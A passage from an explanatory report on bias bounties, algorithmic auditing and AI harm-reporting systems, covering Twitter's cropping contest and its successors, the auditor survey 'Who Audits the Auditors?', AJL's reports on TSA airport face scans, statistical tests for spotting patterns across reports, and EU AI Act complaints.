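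Kucenko and colleagues also record a related complaint from Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. He said the contest examined a relatively unimportant algorithm, while those that targeted advertisements and ordered the timeline stayed closed.

AJL answered this kind of objection by claiming less for bounties. Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that they were a small step and companies also needed internal teams, outside researchers, independent auditors and significant regulation. This is a sensible position, but in taking it AJL largely conceded Kulynych's point. If a harmful design is profitable, the pressure to change it has to come from one of those other sources.

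### Who controls a bounty

Queer in AI, an organisation of queer AI researchers, discussed control of bias bounties in a workshop at the FAccT conference. In one exercise, groups extended an existing list of AI harms to cover queer people with several marginalised identities. In another, they chose an AI system and listed the harms it might cause, and they could also redesign the bounty format. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, 2023) reports that the nine discussion groups went well beyond scoring harms and questioned who should own a bounty.

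A company that runs its own bounty decides what counts as a harm and which problems it will pay to fix. Some participants suspected that companies might hold bounties mainly to look responsible. Some platforms also restrict discussion of sexuality, so a report of bias against queer people might itself break their community guidelines.

Participants also face a risk that security researchers normally don't. Announcing a prize for finding bias against trans people may out the winner. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting winners stay anonymous, as one winner of Twitter's contest did, but anonymity doesn't protect people from the hateful material they may have to look at during testing.

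Workshop participants instead preferred a bounty run by the affected community. The community could then set its own priorities and object to a system before anyone built it. The community would still need the company's cooperation to see inside the system or get anything repaired, the same difficulty AJL found with unwilling targets.

The criticism deserves some weight because two of the co-authors, Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, had helped run Twitter's contest. But the participants were mostly researchers, and the full paper, *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), acknowledges that people uncomfortable being seen near LGBTQIA+ spaces were less likely to be represented. These people probably have the most to fear from being outed.

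### After Twitter

By early 2022, the research firm Forrester had predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties that year, and HackerOne had said that "a handful" of its clients were exploring bounties for flaws in AI, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*. But the October 2025 overview by Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have held a bias bounty on its own AI tool.

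The overview's five programmes were quite different from one another:

| Organiser | Year | Task | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Find harms in the image cropper | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Build a model that labels skin tone, perceived gender and age group in artificial faces | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Find discriminatory answers from a language model | $24,000 |
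| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Test clients' language models privately | Varies with the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Several contests, on subjects from chatbot failures to tree planting | About $10,000 per contest |

People from Twitter's contest ran two of the other four. The founders of the non-profit Bias Buccaneers had organised the contest, and Chowdhury went on to lead another non-profit, Humane Intelligence. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation reported that Bias Buccaneers had "soft commitments" for at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues could not find those bounties or the winners of the group's first one, and its website no longer worked.

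Humane Intelligence planned ten challenges with support from Google.org, and the overview describes three. Many of the tasks were only loosely related to reporting harm. In one, participants built a model to recognise extremist images, and in another they worked out where trees would grow best in India.

The Defense Department's contest was closer to Twitter's. Entrants did not need to code, and the winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

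All five organisers were American, and every programme was a time-limited contest. Four of the contests were open to the public, but most winners had technical or quantitative backgrounds. AJL had warned against a community that overvalues technical skill, and open registration alone didn't prevent that. Humane Intelligence tried separate levels for beginners and, in its tree-planting challenge, a prize for written arguments. Kucenko and colleagues thought this was a step in the right direction.

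UK government guidance and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both recommended bias bounties, but this didn't persuade companies to take part either. Like Raji, Kayser-Bril thought companies had little commercial or regulatory reason to do so. Fear of bad publicity probably put them off too. After Twitter volunteered its algorithm for inspection, an NBC News headline called it racist, "ageist, ableist and Islamophobic".

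Researchers have also proposed setting the reward more automatically. In a framework by Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, which the overview describes, a participant identifies a group for which a model performs badly and submits a better model for that group. The organiser checks the improvement on separate data and merges the two models. The payment can depend on the size of the improvement and of the group, so AJL's criticism of Twitter's rubric would apply here too. The method also can't correct for people missing from the data.

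The overview's search ended in November 2024 and covered only English-language sources, so it can't show whether bias bounties became more common in 2025 or 2026. Bounties for AI safety have done better, and Rethink Priorities added a note to its 2023 report saying that these bounties had since become more established. Chowdhury had hoped to turn Twitter's contest into a permanent programme, but by October 2025 the company, now called X, had not held another public contest. An undated version of X's security bounty policy on HackerOne excludes problems with AI models and directs people to an xAI email address.

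## The survey of algorithmic auditors and the case for harm reporting

A voluntary bounty covers only the companies that choose to run one. Another way to find harm is an algorithmic audit, in which someone evaluates a system against set criteria and gives the findings to its owner, the public or a regulator. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, looked at how auditors work and whether they consider reports from people the systems had harmed. A 2023 version lists two more authors, Emma Harvey and Martha Czernuszenko.

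The three original authors all worked on CRASH, which set out to give people a way to report harm, and they ran the survey in September and October 2021, while the project was under way. The paper never names CRASH and cites AJL's bug bounty report only in a footnote, but the paper and the report share an idea from computer security. If interviewees didn't know what a harm reporting system was, the researchers explained that security teams record, verify and escalate incidents, and asked whether the interviewees did anything similar for algorithmic harms.

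### Three kinds of auditor

First-party auditors are teams inside the company being audited, like the one that studied Twitter's image cropper. Second-party auditors are the company's contractors. Third-party auditors are independent and have no contract with the company, like the ProPublica journalists who showed that a tool for predicting repeat offenses wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

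Companies have an incentive to present hired auditors as independent. The hiring software firm pymetrics marketed a study of its product as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

Independence can limit an auditor's access, though. No first-party auditor in the survey lacked the data or technical access they needed, while 58 per cent of second-party and 50 per cent of third-party auditors did. But half of the third-party auditors always disclosed their results, while some first- and second-party auditors rarely or never could. The groups were very small (12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors). Bug bounties involve a similar trade-off between access and freedom to publish.

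### Who answered the survey

The team catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on audits or closely related work. They held 10 interviews, then invited the people on their list to take an anonymous survey, and 57 did. Another 95 responses came in after the team shared the survey on social media and in AJL's newsletter, making 152 in total. Only 56 of the respondents had personally worked on an audit.

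Many of the other respondents probably heard about the survey because they already followed AJL, and such people are likely to favour regulation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent auditors in general. Ninety respondents were from the United States, one auditor each came from Africa, Asia and South America, and the materials were all in English. The team didn't systematically look for people who run community-led audits, and didn't collect demographic information about auditors.

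### What respondents wanted and what auditors could do

Of the 152 respondents, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits, 53 per cent for high-stakes systems only and 42 per cent for all systems. Eighty-two per cent supported mandatory disclosure of results, but they were split between full publication and key metrics only. The paper sometimes presents these figures as the views of auditors, but most of the respondents weren't auditors.

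The auditors' accounts of their own work are better evidence. Of the 43 auditors asked in the survey to link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and only four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me". This is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law, because clients could then no longer avoid it by choosing a more discreet auditor.

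An audit doesn't guarantee that problems will be fixed. Of 43 auditors, 28 (65 per cent) had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53 per cent) lacked the power to require changes before release. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the organisation didn't make. Those changes could include minor suggestions as well as serious warnings, so it is hard to know how alarming this figure is.

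Auditors ranked cost and many organisations' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees attributed this unwillingness to fear of legal liability, since a company can no longer claim ignorance once an audit finds discrimination.

### Few auditors relied on reports of harm

Harm incident reporting lets people report harm they have experienced from a deployed system. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about it, 35 per cent either didn't know about it or didn't include it in their audits. Another 30 per cent considered such reports but didn't treat them as critical. The paper later says that 65 per cent thought analysing real-world harm was important, but that figure seems to include the 30 per cent, so the share who treated reports as critical was apparently closer to a third.

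Some auditors wanted to use incident reports but couldn't get them. Of 43 auditors, 18 (42 per cent) lacked access to reports of incidents after a system's release, and 15 (35 per cent) lacked access to people who had dealt with the system.

Having a reporting system isn't enough either. The internal audit lead at a social media company called theirs a good example of how having one "doesn't automatically solve the problem". The authors took this to mean that few people used it. Frida Polli, chief executive of pymetrics, said that anyone could send feedback but "we don't solicit information". A firm that waits for complaints will probably hear little from rejected job applicants, who may not know that software assessed them.

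This is why the paper's recommendation on notifying people matters for reporting as well. The authors made six recommendations, and considered the first four widely supported and the last two more controversial:

| Recommendation | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clear standards | Wide: 95% wanted mandatory audits |
| Notify people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Wide: second of 13 regulatory priorities |
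| Require disclosure of key audit findings | Wide: 82% wanted mandatory disclosure |
| Consider real-world harm, including through standard incident reporting and response | Wide: incident reporting ranked third of 13 |
| Involve the people most at risk of harm | Mixed: 19 of 46 auditors (41%) called this critical |
| Evaluate auditors formally and consider accrediting them | Low for accreditation: 75 respondents ranked it last |

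Accreditation might keep out careless auditors, but it could also become a formality, or exclude the journalists and community groups who have exposed many of the harms. "Who Audits the Auditors?" recommended only that policymakers consider it, which seems reasonable because there was little agreement on what a good audit involves.

They wanted lawmakers to require both the makers and the operators of AI systems to accept harm reports, and to set standards for responding. In the case of the dismissed teacher, the requirement would cover the school district as well as the software vendor.

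### AJL collects reports from airports

AJL has a public form for reporting harm, on a page called *Share Your Story. Spark Change*. The form covers subjects from housing to healthcare, and AJL promises a reply within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 hours at weekends. It says the reports will help it create content and strengthen its advocacy, but it doesn't promise to take up anyone's case. The page gives no figures for how many people have written in or what came of their reports.

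AJL's best-documented collection of reports concerns a single system, the face scans that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) performs on passengers at US airports. The scans are officially voluntary. In 2023 AJL launched a campaign called Freedom Flyers, in which it told travellers that they could refuse the scans and asked them to fill in a "scorecard" about what happened.

Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, analysed the results. AJL had received 864 responses by 2 June 2025. The authors set aside those from before March 2024, when the TSA considered the programme fully operational, and those about other agencies or airlines. The remaining 420 covered 91 airports:

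- Officers had asked only four travellers for their consent to a scan.
- 311 travellers (74 per cent) said they had received no clear information about the programme.
- Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 weren't sure.
- Of the 174 who didn't ask, 83 didn't know they could and 48 said the scan happened before they had a chance.
- Of the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment.

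The percentages don't measure how often these things happen to travellers in general, because AJL found its respondents through its own website, newsletters and social media. More than half of them had asked to opt out, surely a far higher share than in an ordinary security queue, and people with a bad experience had more reason to write in. A biased sample can still show that a problem exists, and dozens of people at different airports independently described scans that they had no chance to refuse.

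The TSA's complaint system had missed much of this. A US government privacy board found only 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. The TSA's complaint categories didn't include facial recognition, and people are less likely to report a problem when the form has no place for it. The two counts aren't directly comparable, though, because they cover different periods and AJL was actively asking for responses.

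AJL used the reports as evidence in its call for a halt to the scans. It also presented early findings to the US Commission on Civil Rights and met TSA officials. Fight for the Future's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025) promoted the findings while a bipartisan bill on the subject was before Congress. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* later mentioned the travellers' accounts in a discussion of whether people can really decline the scans. AJL's effort is quite close to the community reporting that CRASH had planned, although it offers travellers no individual remedy.

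### How to find a pattern in individual reports

AJL left open whether the scans affected some groups more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this kind of question in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, which they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. Raji was a co-author.

The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. In the example of the dismissed teacher, suppose that 2,000 of the district's 20,000 teachers are over 60. If age makes no difference, they should send in about 10 per cent of the complaints. Suppose enough complaints arrive to establish that their share is at least 17.5 per cent, or 1.75 times the expected share.

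The software might be treating older teachers worse, or they might simply be more willing to complain. To separate the two, the paper uses the ratio of reports to actual cases of harm. If this ratio is at most 1.25 times as high for the over-60s as for teachers overall, then:

relative risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

Teachers over 60 therefore suffer the harm at least 40 per cent more often than the average teacher. If they might be twice as ready to complain, the same calculation shows only that they suffer it at least 0.875 times as often as the average, so the reports no longer show that they are worse off.

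Whoever uses this method must know the make-up of the whole affected population and have a plausible limit on how much more one group reports than others. That limit can't be worked out from the reports alone. AJL, for instance, would have to know who passes through the airport scanners and how much more likely some travellers are to fill in a scorecard.

The test must also account for reports that arrive over time, because checking many groups after every report will eventually turn up a suspicious imbalance by chance. One version of the test works like a gambler who bets that a group is over-represented. The gambler's money grows with each report from the group and shrinks with each report from anyone else, and the test raises an alarm only when the winnings are too large to attribute to luck. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the gambler must turn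 $1 into $290.

Dai and colleagues tried this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The betting test looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so this was easier than finding an unknown problem.

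Their second test used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. The data contained no complaints, so they simulated which rejected applicants would complain. In the scenario where applicants with healthier finances complained most, a low threshold (1.2 times the expected share) triggered an alarm after an average of 638 reports. The first group flagged really was about 1.7 times as likely as average to be denied a loan despite healthy finances. With a threshold of 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 reports.

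A small charity would struggle to collect that many. Small groups are at a further disadvantage, because the test finds the larger of two equally harmed groups first. Costanza-Chock objected that Twitter's scoring gave researchers less reason to look for harm to trans people, and the same objection therefore applies here to some extent.

### Reporting systems in 2026

The June 2026 version of *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, another paper by Dai, Raji and colleagues, found no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Bug bounties usually deal with one report at a time, while the paper proposes a system that looks for patterns across reports and acts when it finds one.

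The paper compares two US government databases. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but the authors know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together. The vaccine database that supplied the myocarditis reports is used to find patterns across reports, and has revealed several side effects. The authors prefer the vaccine model. For someone like the dismissed teacher, however, a duty to respond like the one banks have may be worth more than evidence of a pattern, and a good system would need both.

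Outside projects can find patterns without the company's help. FairFare collected pay data from rideshare drivers, which helped them organise and led to legislative change. But such projects often depend on grants and may close when the money runs out, and a company can ignore what they find.

A 2023 US executive order required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up a central record of incidents in which AI caused harm, including through bias, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

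Article 85 of the EU AI Act now lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about the systems that its AI Office supervises directly. The tool requires people's names and contact details, which may deter some of those most at risk. Complaints about other systems must go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

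Complaints under Article 85 of the EU AI Act are narrower than the harm reporting that AJL's survey paper recommended, because they have to allege a breach of the Act. A system can cause serious harm without breaking any of the Act's rules. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU has also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and evaluating workers. Authorities must take complaints into account when they monitor the market, but Article 85 itself doesn't give complainants compensation or a reversed decision. They would have to seek those separately, for example in court.
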